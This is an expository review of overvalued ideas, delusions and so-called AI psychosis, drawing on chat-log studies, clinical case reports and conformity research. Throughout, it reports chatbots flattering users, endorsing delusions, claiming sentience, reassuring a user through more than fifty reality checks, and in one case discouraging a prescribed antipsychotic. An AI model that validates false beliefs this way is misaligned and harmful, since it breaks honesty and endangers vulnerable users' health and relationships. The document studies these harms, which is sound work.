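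Emil Kraepelin described a master tailor who locked a creditor and a bailiff in his house and was convicted of false imprisonment. A newspaper mocked the affair, then later published a full report with the words "master tailor" in large type. The tailor sued the paper three times, lost, and appealed to higher and higher courts and finally to the Emperor. He wrote his petitions mostly at night, while still running his business. Much of this fits an overvalued idea, since his grievance began with a real humiliation and came to dominate his life. But he also came to believe that Freemasons and Jewish financiers had obstructed the whole legal system, which sounds delusional. Kraepelin first classed such cases as a form of paranoia but later removed them from that category. Wernicke had allowed for delusions forming around an overvalued idea, so both labels may apply to one person at different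 times.

Whether a conspiracy believer has an overvalued idea depends on the definition used. Someone who spends every evening on a theory that thousands of others hold could have one under ICD-11, but not under DSM-5, because others share the belief. *Soaring seas, forest fires and deadly drought*, on climate conspiracy theories, quotes a textbook definition that would include this person: a comprehensible idea "pursued by the patient beyond the bounds of reason". Many people who accept the same theory seldom think about it, and they have a mistaken conviction rather than an overvalued idea.

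An amateur who is sure he has made a mathematical breakthrough resembles the "cranky inventors" Jaspers mentioned. He may just be wrong, or even right, and working on a proof every night is not a symptom. Asking what would change his mind, and seeing what he does when he gets it, is more revealing. If he says "a counterexample", receives one and abandons the proof, his belief was an ordinary one. It looks overvalued if he gives up sleep and his job to repair the proof after each refutation because he can't bear to be an ordinary person again. A clinician would also have to consider mania, in which people with inflated ideas of their talents can develop delusions of having invented nonexistent devices.

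### Why such a person might be receptive

In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) suggest that some reported cases of "AI psychosis" may be overvalued ideas that a sycophantic chatbot has reinforced, but say that these cannot be reliably distinguished from other conditions using existing reports. The argument for why this might happen is that someone preoccupied with an idea may lack other listeners and so value the chatbot's agreement.

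A preoccupied person has more reason to keep talking about his subject, and the more he talks to a chatbot, the more agreeing replies he can receive. A chatbot is also available at night, when the tailor wrote his petitions. However, preoccupation doesn't necessarily lead to conversation. The jealous husband McKenna interviewed spent his time checking his wife's underwear, and someone with anorexia may avoid mentioning food to a chatbot that might tell her to eat. Long use can also come before preoccupation. A man who asks a chatbot an idle question about prime numbers may become preoccupied because it tells him he has found something important. To know which led to which, researchers would need to measure preoccupation before the conversations began.

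Other people eventually get bored or irritated with someone who has an overvalued idea, or tell him he is wrong. Augustin and colleagues point out that a chatbot may go on exploring a troubling line of thought indefinitely. If Wernicke was right that opposing ideas gradually weaken an overvalued one, a chatbot that never offers them could help to preserve it. Rahman and colleagues make this argument about social media, where algorithms select what a user already likes. But a friend who has stopped listening offers no opposing ideas either, and a chatbot that mentions one innocent explanation may help more than that friend does. Someone whose belief is common in an online group already has listeners who don't tire of it. Objections also don't always help. The tailor heard them from one court after another and concluded that the judges were prejudiced.

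Agreement may also matter more to someone whose sense of self depends on the belief. Mullen and Linscott's finding about other people's reactions supports this, though they did not study chatbots. Dork and colleagues propose a loop in which a threat to something the person values causes distress, the person seeks reassurance, and the relief strengthens the belief. They say this model still needs testing.

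There are also good reasons to doubt this last step. The tailor wanted the courts to vindicate him, and a chatbot's sympathy might have seemed worthless by comparison. He also became mistrustful as soon as an interviewer asked whether he might be mistaken, so one cautious sentence from a chatbot could have ended the conversation. Veale describes patients with anorexia as more concerned with their own values than with any external standard, which contrasts with Mullen and Linscott's finding. Some overvalued ideas are also unwelcome to the people who hold them. A woman who is convinced that she has cancer may want to be told she is healthy, and that comforting reply would contradict her belief. The argument about agreement works better for beliefs that people are proud of, such as the belief that they have made a mathematical discovery or are fighting for a just cause.

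### What could change when confidence cannot

A person who is already certain can hardly become more confident. If reinforcement means only a rise in confidence, this is a serious objection to the whole argument. It applies less to people who still have doubts, and Barton and colleagues classified the beliefs of only five of their 21 patients as delusional.

A small rise in confidence can matter when someone is already nearly certain. Suppose one man is 95% sure of his theory and another is 99% sure, a difference that a questionnaire might barely register. Both then learn something that is twenty times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the first man's confidence should fall to 49%, and the second's only to 83%.

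Agreement could also change a belief's content without making the person more confident in it. The tailor's suspicion began with an attorney and spread to a clerk, the public prosecutor, several judges and the press. This happened without a chatbot, but one that suggested new connections could have made it happen faster. The belief might also take up more of his time, leaving less for his work and family, even if he became no surer of it.

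The most important change may be in how people act on their beliefs. McKenna noticed how consistently his patients acted on theirs, and the jealous husband eventually killed his wife. The tailor spent years of nights on his petitions, which brought his family close to ruin. A chatbot can draft a petition in a minute and get the legal terms right, which removes some of the effort that limits how many a person sends. But someone who can complain to a chatbot every evening may feel less need to write to the court.

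A study of people with overvalued ideas should record how sure each person is of the belief, how many separate claims it contains, how many hours a day it occupies and what the person does about it. It should compare these people with others who are just as sure of something they care little about. If overvaluation makes people more receptive to agreement, the same agreeing replies from a chatbot should change these measures more in the first group.

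## Overvalued ideas and delusions in real chatbot conversations

No published study appears to have measured overvalued ideas in people who use chatbots. The evidence consists of chat logs, hospital records and case reports, mostly from researchers looking for delusions. It can show what beliefs come up in these conversations and how chatbots respond, but it can only indirectly show whether an overvalued idea makes someone more receptive to a chatbot's agreement.

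### Nineteen people's chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The participants were recruited through a public survey, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how often chatbot use leads to delusions, or how these conversations differ from equally long ones that did no harm.

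The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as endorsing a delusion or dismissing counterevidence. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message together with the three before it and score how well each code fitted. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below the raters' agreement with one another (0.61). The study's percentages are therefore approximate.

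Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of chatbot messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Moore and colleagues say in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. Both figures include messages that summarize what the user has just said, which therapists also do and which doesn't necessarily imply agreement. These summaries made up 36.3% of chatbot messages.

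Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Some users performed rituals, believed they had supernatural powers or felt that someone was watching them.

The logs average more than 20,000 messages each, which suggests that many of these people were preoccupied. But it's unclear from the logs whether the preoccupation began before they started using the chatbot. The study's definition of a delusion also excludes many typical overvalued ideas, because it covers only beliefs that are impossible or highly implausible. The worker who spends every evening dwelling on his suspicion that his colleagues exclude him might write thousands of messages without meeting that definition, since colleagues do sometimes exclude people.

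When discussing their results, Moore and colleagues cite cognitive models of psychosis in which an overvalued idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it uncritically than if they test it against reality. The logs fit these models, but they would look much the same if the users had been deluded from the start or had begun with no strong belief.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long as they did after other messages. The romance may have prolonged the conversations, or people who were already absorbed in them may have been more likely to become romantic.

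### How often chatbots confirm false beliefs

A random sample gives a better idea of how common such conversations are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", their potential to give the user false beliefs. The rating was mild if Claude let a mistaken statistic pass, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusional belief or fabricated information.

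Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100.

These rates could be too low, because the screening missed about a tenth of relevant conversations and people who act on a false belief may never tell the chatbot. They could also be too high if the model rated some moderate cases as severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Because the outcome is so rare, a few errors per ten thousand conversations would change the rates considerably.

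The rates also count conversations, not people. Someone with an overvalued idea might discuss it in hundreds of conversations or in a single very long one. Augustin and colleagues also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that estimate counts people, so the similarity between the two percentages is a coincidence.

In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, Claude distorted reality mostly by validating what users already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. The most common subject was what other people think or feel, as in the worker's suspicion. Users typically sought validation and built on it, but rarely tested their beliefs. In one group of severe cases, Claude treated coincidences and ordinary events at work as proof of a conspiracy against the user. In about 50 conversations where users had adopted distorted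 beliefs, some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues count questions such as "am I crazy?" as requests for validation. Some probably were, but a person might also ask because he has real doubts. To protect privacy, the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone returned to the same belief in later conversations. Case reports contain more of the person's history.

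### Four cases

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot, in a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. During a period of prolonged chatbot use, little sleep and prescribed stimulants, she came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. When she reached hospital, she was agitated, with racing thoughts and pressured speech.

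She recovered with treatment but relapsed three months later. According to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, she had gone back to long conversations with the chatbot, which she called Alfred, and had again lost sleep, this time while travelling. She also feared that the AI was taking control of her phone. But she had also stopped taking antipsychotics and resumed her ADHD medication, so the relapse is not clear evidence that the chatbot was responsible.

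Her belief fits a delusion better than an overvalued idea, which would have to dominate her life without being part of a wider illness. It came with other symptoms of acute illness and subsided with treatment both times. The belief doesn't count as an overvalued idea just because the wish behind it is understandable, as many bereaved people long to hear from the person they have lost.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who shared a chatbot transcript with his doctors. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected. When he asked GPT-4o whether he had created a parallel universe, it treated this as a change in his perception but told him he might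 be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked about mania, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding".

The chatbot did not agree with everything, and also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. His beliefs were manic delusions, which faded as he recovered. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had taken a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot. The evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment is stronger than the evidence that it helped cause the episode, because he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the olanzapine.

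*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually started discussing personal matters with it. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market in a way that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

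Secret membership of a resistance movement and severe mania point to a delusion, although the gradual start and topical subject might suggest an overvalued idea. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case is stronger evidence than one involving drugs or earlier psychosis. But mania often first appears in early adulthood, and it makes people sleep less, talk more and take up ambitious projects, so some of the intensive chatbot use may have been an early symptom of mania.

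The best-known press case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose story Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman told in *The New York Times* in 2025. He started with a question about mathematics related to his son's schoolwork. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics, and he tried to warn government agencies about what it could do. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe an unnamed user whose story matches Brooks's, and they add that this user became anxious and paranoid and ate and slept badly.

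Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times, and it reassured him. He finally described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real, and he stopped believing in it. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation for the newspaper saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks's therapist doubted that he was psychotic.

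For those three weeks his belief dominated his life as an overvalued idea would. But he kept looking for reasons to doubt it and gave it up when he found a good one, unlike the tailor who went on petitioning after every defeat. He lacked the mathematical training to check the work himself, and the chatbot kept giving him the same wrong answer. Selective or false information could explain much of what happened, even if he had no earlier fixation. The chatbot also praised the idea before he became preoccupied with it, so the preoccupation can't explain why he was receptive to that early praise.

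None of the four people clearly began with an overvalued idea. But three of the reports come from doctors who treated people in an acute crisis, and someone with an overvalued idea may keep working and never see a psychiatrist. Many such people could be using chatbots without appearing in this literature.

### Whether the chatbot started the belief

Psychiatrists classify these cases by the chatbot's role. The chatbot is a catalyst if it brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, an amplifier if it makes existing symptoms worse, and a coauthor if it helps to develop a harmful story over many exchanges. It can also be the object of the delusion, when the person holds false beliefs about the chatbot.

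If the worker were developing psychosis, a chatbot that strengthened his existing suspicion would be an amplifier. A chatbot that worked out with him, over many evenings, how the manager directed the plot would be a coauthor. If he decided that the chatbot was secretly reporting to the manager, it would be the object. He might believe this even if the chatbot had never agreed with him. The categories overlap, since one long conversation could include all three.

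Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, used these categories to study records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 for words related to AI, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then judged whether chatbot use had worsened each patient's psychosis, had been harmless, or was not mentioned in the notes even though the patient's delusions involved AI.

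Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 (0.013%) of 215,712 patients who received mental health care. The chatbot was an amplifier in 18 of these cases and the object in six, which leaves at most four in which it was the catalyst.

Of these 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. The chatbot didn't necessarily cause the episode, because a first episode often follows months of milder symptoms, and a chatbot can amplify an illness that no doctor has yet diagnosed. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. They may accept the chatbot's explanation because they don't yet have a settled one of their own, rather than because they are attached to an idea they already treasure.

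Among patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, only 29% were in a first episode. The difference might arise because people in a first episode tend to be younger, and younger people use chatbots more. The 17 patients whose chatbot use was harmless are a better comparison because they also used chatbots. In an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the share of first episodes was also significantly higher among the 28 than among these 17. Chatbot use alone is therefore a less likely explanation, but 17 patients are too few to rule out age or other differences.

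The 0.013% is a share of all 215,712 patients, most of whom did not have psychosis, so it doesn't measure the risk for someone who does. The search also missed any patients whose clinicians had not written about AI. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's known sycophancy. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had more reason to ask about chatbot use.

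The study could not have found overvalued ideas on their own, because it excluded everyone without a psychotic disorder. A Danish study of psychiatric records may come closer to finding them. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, and lists eating disorders among the most common problems, along with delusions and suicidal thoughts. Anorexia can involve overvalued ideas, but patients can also use a chatbot to count calories or plan a fast. Harm to someone with an eating disorder therefore doesn't show that the chatbot strengthened a belief by agreeing with it.

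The psychiatrist John Torous said in an interview in Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that chatbots very rarely act as a catalyst. Clinical records can't easily settle whether he is right, because doctors usually learn about the early weeks of an illness afterwards, from patients who may not remember them well. Dated chat logs could help. Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) plan to compare patients' logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

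### How a belief might grow over many exchanges

Dohnány and colleagues suggest that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which shapes the next reply. The researchers compare this to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

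They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia who was troubled by an event at work. Another played the chatbot, with one of six personalities that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The simulated user's paranoia increased the chatbot's, and vice versa.

A simulated user may be much easier to influence than a real one. Language models tend to go along with the text they are given, so a model playing a worried employee might accept a suggestion that a real employee would find absurd. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, because they assumed a chatbot might gradually start doing this in a long conversation. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation reveals little about human thinking. The simulation is better evidence that chatbots adapt to a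 paranoid user.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* looked for the same loop in the chat logs of 19 people, recruited largely through the Human Line Project. The researchers labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of another by the user or the chatbot. A model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

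A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but this effect faded faster than the chatbot's weaker effect on the user. After about two turns the chatbot's effect was larger, but it had fallen to roughly a seventh of its initial strength, so any single message had little lasting influence. Influence could build up only if new delusional messages kept arriving.

Over whole conversations, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a chatbot has called a theory revolutionary, that statement is part of the text its next replies are based on. Starting a new conversation could remove this influence, but users don't always want that. One user Moore and colleagues studied asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one new conversation after another.

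These results show which messages tended to follow which, but they don't establish that one caused the other. A sleepless night might make a user write more delusional messages for hours, whatever the chatbot replied. The labelling could also have created some of the pattern. The language model that labelled each message also received the three before it as input, so it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous remark delusional if the remark followed a delusional reply from the chatbot.

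To explain such a loop, Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot mirrors the user's language, tailors its content to his history and concerns, and validates the result. They cite a study of 1,319 conversations in which GPT-4o adapted to the user's style mainly at the first message, while users moved gradually towards the chatbot's style. If meaning shifts in a similar way, the user may find his own idea expressed in increasingly persuasive language without noticing how much the chatbot has added.

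In one case reported in the press, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages on a receipt from a Chinese restaurant. ChatGPT praised his eye and claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies. The man had supplied only a general suspicion, and the chatbot turned it into specific claims about people he knew.

Examples like this make the spiral plausible, but chatbots also mirror users, personalise replies and validate what people say when they ask about holidays and job applications. An overvalued idea is only one possible reason why a few users become deluded, alongside mania, drugs, lack of sleep and early psychosis. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Researchers would have to vary mirroring, personalisation and validation separately, and they could not ethically do this with people at risk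 of psychosis.

### When a chatbot argues against the belief

Conversations with AI can also weaken long-held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A control group that discussed an unrelated subject showed no comparable change.

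Belief also fell among people who said the theory was important to their view of themselves. These participants came closest to having overvalued ideas, and their result counts against the assumption that emotional investment makes a belief immune to argument. But people can value a theory without losing sleep and friends over it, and most participants still leaned towards believing the theory after the conversation.

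Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) later found that the effect was about as strong when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In another follow-up, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that it depended on the chatbot giving facts and evidence. This agrees with the political experiments, in which one-sided facts changed attitudes more than validation did.

Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. The chatbot raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Because participants began undecided, this was persuasion rather than reinforcement of an existing belief. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and instructing the chatbot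 to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote a conspiracy theory.

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which side the chatbot would take. Users at home influence this themselves, and those in Sharma and colleagues' sample seldom asked Claude to test their beliefs. Even users who do ask may get reassurance, as Brooks did. Another chatbot can interrupt this reinforcement. The man in Shah and Morrin's report later gave the same prompt to a different model, which advised him to see a doctor.

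Success in countering conspiracy theories may not extend to delusions, since *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Challenging an overvalued idea might work better if the person can still say what would change their mind. Researchers could ask such people what evidence would persuade them, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that discusses that evidence or one that discusses something else. They would need to follow participants for months, because someone may concede a point in conversation and still spend the next evening on the same idea.

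## Conformity and the problem of a partner who already agrees

A user brings confirmation bias and overvalued ideas to a conversation. Conformity also depends on the other party, who must hold a view that the user can move towards. It therefore does not easily explain the effects of an agreeable chatbot, which has usually already accepted the user's view. The classic evidence for conformity comes from experiments in which everyone else disagreed with the participant.

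### Asch's lines

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch describes showing two cards to groups of seven to nine male students in a classroom. One card had a single line and the other had three. The students had to say aloud which of the three lines matched the single one. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The lines they chose were off by at least three quarters of an inch, which was easy to see. The remaining student sat near the end, so he heard most of the others before he answered.

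Asch tested 123 students in this way, and 36.8% of their answers on the 12 misleading trials were wrong. Among 37 students who judged the lines alone, the figure was below 1% (Asch, 1956, *Studies of Independence and Conformity*). About a quarter of the 123 never gave a wrong answer, and slightly more than a quarter gave one on at least eight of the 12 trials. Asch stressed that most answers were correct despite the pressure.

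A single opponent had little effect on the student, who was wrong 3.6% of the time. He was wrong 13.6% of the time with two opponents and 31.8% with three. Adding more opponents after that made little difference.

The basic result has held up. *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, describes a 2023 Swiss replication in which 33% of answers were wrong, or 25% when participants earned a franc for each correct one. The same study found a conformity rate of 38% for opinions on political statements, which are closer than line lengths to what people discuss with chatbots.

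### Why people conform

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished informational from normative influence. They defined informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence as an influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", meaning expectations that bring people closer when met and alienate them when unmet.

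In a repeat of Asch's experiment, 101 students each faced 24 misleading trials. Students who sat in the same room as three of the researchers' assistants made 7.1 errors on average. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.9. Errors rose to 12.5 among 15 students behind partitions who were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Following the others' wrong answers made a group less likely to win, yet seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the group.

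The students behind partitions had little to gain from fitting in, so Deutsch and Gerard concluded that they were treating the other answers as information. But some students had not realised their answers were anonymous, so normative influence may explain part of the 5.9 errors. Deutsch and Gerard added that a measuring or computing machine could influence someone in much the same way, and researchers have since tested this idea with AI advisers.

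People can also go along with others without changing their minds, which psychologists call public compliance. If their beliefs do change, psychologists call it private acceptance. Asch's interviews suggested that both occurred. Some students quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right", while others gave wrong answers to avoid spoiling his results. BCcampus' textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* notes that informational influence normally leads to private acceptance.

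Public conformity and private changes of opinion can also occur together. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) includes an experiment in which 170 students gave their opinions on torture in an online chat. They conformed more in public than in private, but the majority still influenced the opinions they gave afterwards. A chatbot reinforces a user's belief only if the user privately becomes surer of it, not if they just type "good point" out of politeness.

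### Nothing to move towards

Asch's students heard other people give answers that differed from their own, and then either moved towards those answers or did not. In a conversation with an agreeable chatbot, the user speaks first and the chatbot adopts his view. Suppose the worker is 60% sure that his colleagues are excluding him, and the chatbot's reply expresses the same confidence. He already agrees with it completely, so conformity in the ordinary sense would leave him at 60%.

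The majority answered correctly on six of the 18 trials in Asch's experiment, and the students made only three errors in 738 answers on those trials. But they would almost certainly have been right anyway, so these trials can't show whether hearing others agree made them more confident.

Social influence might still explain why the worker becomes more certain, in at least four ways. The chatbot might support him against other people, overstate his view, pass for an independent adviser or make him feel that someone else sees the world as he does. More than one of these could happen in the same conversation.

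### An ally against everyone else

The worker's sister may tell him he is imagining things, and two friends may agree with her. On his own, he might give in to the pressure. If the chatbot takes his side, he is no longer the only one defending his view and may hold out.

Asch tested the effect of an ally by giving the student a partner who answered correctly, and errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter gave an answer further from the truth than the majority's. The students felt warmly towards the correct partner but denied that he was the reason for their independence, so chatbot users may also be poor judges of whether an ally has influenced them.

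An ally may reduce conformity even without knowing much about the question. Macmillan's *Conformity*, another textbook chapter, describes a 1971 experiment by Vernon Allen and John Levine in which a dissenter with thick glasses and poor eyesight still reduced conformity on a visual task. A chatbot's agreement may likewise encourage the worker, even though the chatbot has no first-hand information about his office.

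On questions of opinion, however, it may matter whether the ally agrees with the person. *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence* reports an experiment in which a dissenter who gave the correct or popular answer reduced conformity on both visual and opinion questions. A dissenter whose answer was more extreme than the majority's reduced it significantly only on visual questions. An agreeable chatbot takes the user's side, but its support might reduce conformity less for an unusual suspicion than for a popular opinion.

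The main weakness of this explanation is that Asch's partner freed people to report what they could already see, and there is no sign that he made them surer of it than they would have been alone. A chatbot could similarly help the worker resist his sister's attempts to correct him, which is one form of reinforcement, but that doesn't explain how his confidence rises from 60% to 90%. The explanation also can't apply to a user whom nobody has contradicted, perhaps because he has confided only in the chatbot.

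Writing a belief down may have a similar effect, even without an ally. Deutsch and Gerard had some of the students behind partitions write down and sign each answer before they saw the others' answers. These students made 1.4 errors on average, compared with 5.9 for those who didn't write their answers down. Someone who has typed out a suspicion may likewise defend it more firmly whatever the chatbot replies, so an experiment would need a group that writes the belief down and receives no reply.

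If the chatbot works as an ally, its agreement should matter much more to people who know that others disagree with them than to people who have heard no other opinion. How the support ends should also matter. When Asch's partner joined the majority after six trials, the student's errors rose to about the level of someone who had never had a partner, but they rose less when the partner left for an appointment with the dean. This suggests that a user would give in to his friends more readily if the chatbot started agreeing with them than if he lost access to it.

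### A stronger version of the user's own view

The chatbot may agree with the user but state his view more strongly. When the worker writes that his colleagues "seem to leave me out", the chatbot replies that being deliberately excluded must be painful. The worker had not said it was deliberate. If he adopts the stronger wording and the chatbot then goes a little further, he is conforming, in the ordinary sense, to a position that remains stronger than his own.

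Small shifts in confidence can add up quickly. As an invented example, suppose a user is 60% confident in a belief and the chatbot always sounds ten percentage points more confident than he is. If he closes three tenths of that gap in each exchange, he gains three points each time and reaches 90% after ten exchanges, without ever hearing an opinion more than ten points from his own.

A single opponent had little effect in Asch's experiment, which seems to count against this, but the students could see that the opponent was wrong. The motives of colleagues are much harder to judge. Deutsch and Gerard found that people made more errors when they judged the lines from memory (2.6 per series, compared with 2.2 when the lines were in view). Students who began with the memory series also made more errors over the two series together than those who began with the lines in view (5.7 compared with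 4.1). They suggested that giving in once makes a person easier to influence again. This would contribute to a gradual drift, although Deutsch and Gerard were studying open disagreement.

The explanation fails if the chatbot restates the user's view accurately or more mildly. A reply such as "it sounds as though you've felt left out lately" is milder than an accusation, so by the same logic it should make him less sure. Stronger restatements also usually come with reasons. If the chatbot adds that people who plan lunches in advance know whom they are leaving out, he may be responding to that argument rather than to the chatbot's opinion.

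To separate these, researchers could have a chatbot restate people's views in weaker, equally strong or stronger terms, without giving reasons. If people are following the restatement, their confidence should fall in the first group and rise in the third. In the second group it should stay the same, however warmly or often the chatbot agrees.

### Agreement counted as a second opinion

If two people reach the same conclusion separately, each has good reason to become more confident. A user may treat the chatbot's agreement as this kind of independent confirmation. This would be informational influence, and it can happen even if the chatbot never expresses a stronger view than the user's.

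Suppose the worker wants to know whether his colleagues left him out of one lunch on purpose. At first he considers both answers equally likely. His evidence on such questions points to the right answer two times in three, and this time it points to their having done it on purpose. He now puts the odds that they did at 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

He then asks an adviser who is equally accurate and has separate evidence. The adviser will agree with the worker two times in three if the worker is right, but only one time in three if he is wrong, because the adviser would have to make the same mistake. Agreement is therefore twice as likely if the worker is right, which doubles the odds that he is right to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second independent adviser who agrees doubles them again to 8 to 1, or 89%.

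An adviser who echoes him will agree whether he is right or wrong, so his odds should stay at 2 to 1 and his confidence at 67%. If he mistakes the echo for an independent opinion, his confidence will rise to 80%. If he asks the same chatbot on four evenings and counts each answer as a new opinion, his odds will reach 32 to 1, or 97%. This mistake differs from being misled by selective evidence because he has heard no new facts.

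Many chatbots probably fall between these extremes. One might echo the user half the time and otherwise judge independently with the same accuracy as before. It would agree five times in six if he is right and four times in six if he is wrong, so its agreement should raise his confidence only to 71%. Its disagreement should lower his confidence to 50%, just as an independent adviser's would, because the chatbot disagrees only when it judges independently.

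Even a chatbot that isn't sycophantic can fail to be independent, because it has only the worker's account to go on. If he misheard when the others were leaving, it will reason from the same mistake.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggested that users had learned to allow for a chatbot's slant. But many of the students who yielded to the majority in Asch's experiment did so even though they suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first person to answer, rather than judging independently. If they yielded to avoid standing out, though, the result is weak evidence of how people weigh opinions in private.

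If this explanation is right, a chatbot's agreement should make users more confident only when they believe it reached its view independently. Researchers could test this by asking people a question and having a chatbot agree with every answer. They would tell half the participants that the chatbot had answered without seeing their answer, and the other half that it had seen their answer first and would have agreed with anything. Participants who start out 67% confident should rise towards 80% in the first group and stay at 67% in the second. The researchers would need to tell participants the truth about the chatbot when the experiment ended.

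### A shared reality

People also seek agreement because it makes their view of the world feel real. *Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009) sets four conditions for a shared reality. Two people must share an inner state, such as a belief or feeling, and not just behave alike. The state must be about something, such as a new colleague. They must have come to share it because they want to understand that thing or feel connected to each other. Finally, they must feel that they share it.

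Much of the evidence comes from experiments on what people remember after describing someone. In a typical one, students read about a man whose behaviour could seem either independent or aloof. They then described him to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him, and most of them slanted the description to suit the listener. When they later recalled the original text, their memories were slanted in the same direction. In two of the studies, their memories were slanted when they learned that the listener had correctly identified the man from their description, but not when they learned the listener had failed.

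Those students were adjusting to a listener who already had an opinion. In *A Tool for Assessing the Experience of Shared Reality*, Schmalbach, Hennemuth and Echterhoff (2019) tested something closer to a conversation with an agreeable chatbot. Their 218 participants rated possible interpretations of ambiguous pictures and then saw a supposed partner's ratings. When the partner's ratings were close to their own, participants felt more of a shared reality, meaning a sense that they shared the partner's view. The researchers did not measure whether participants became surer of their own views.

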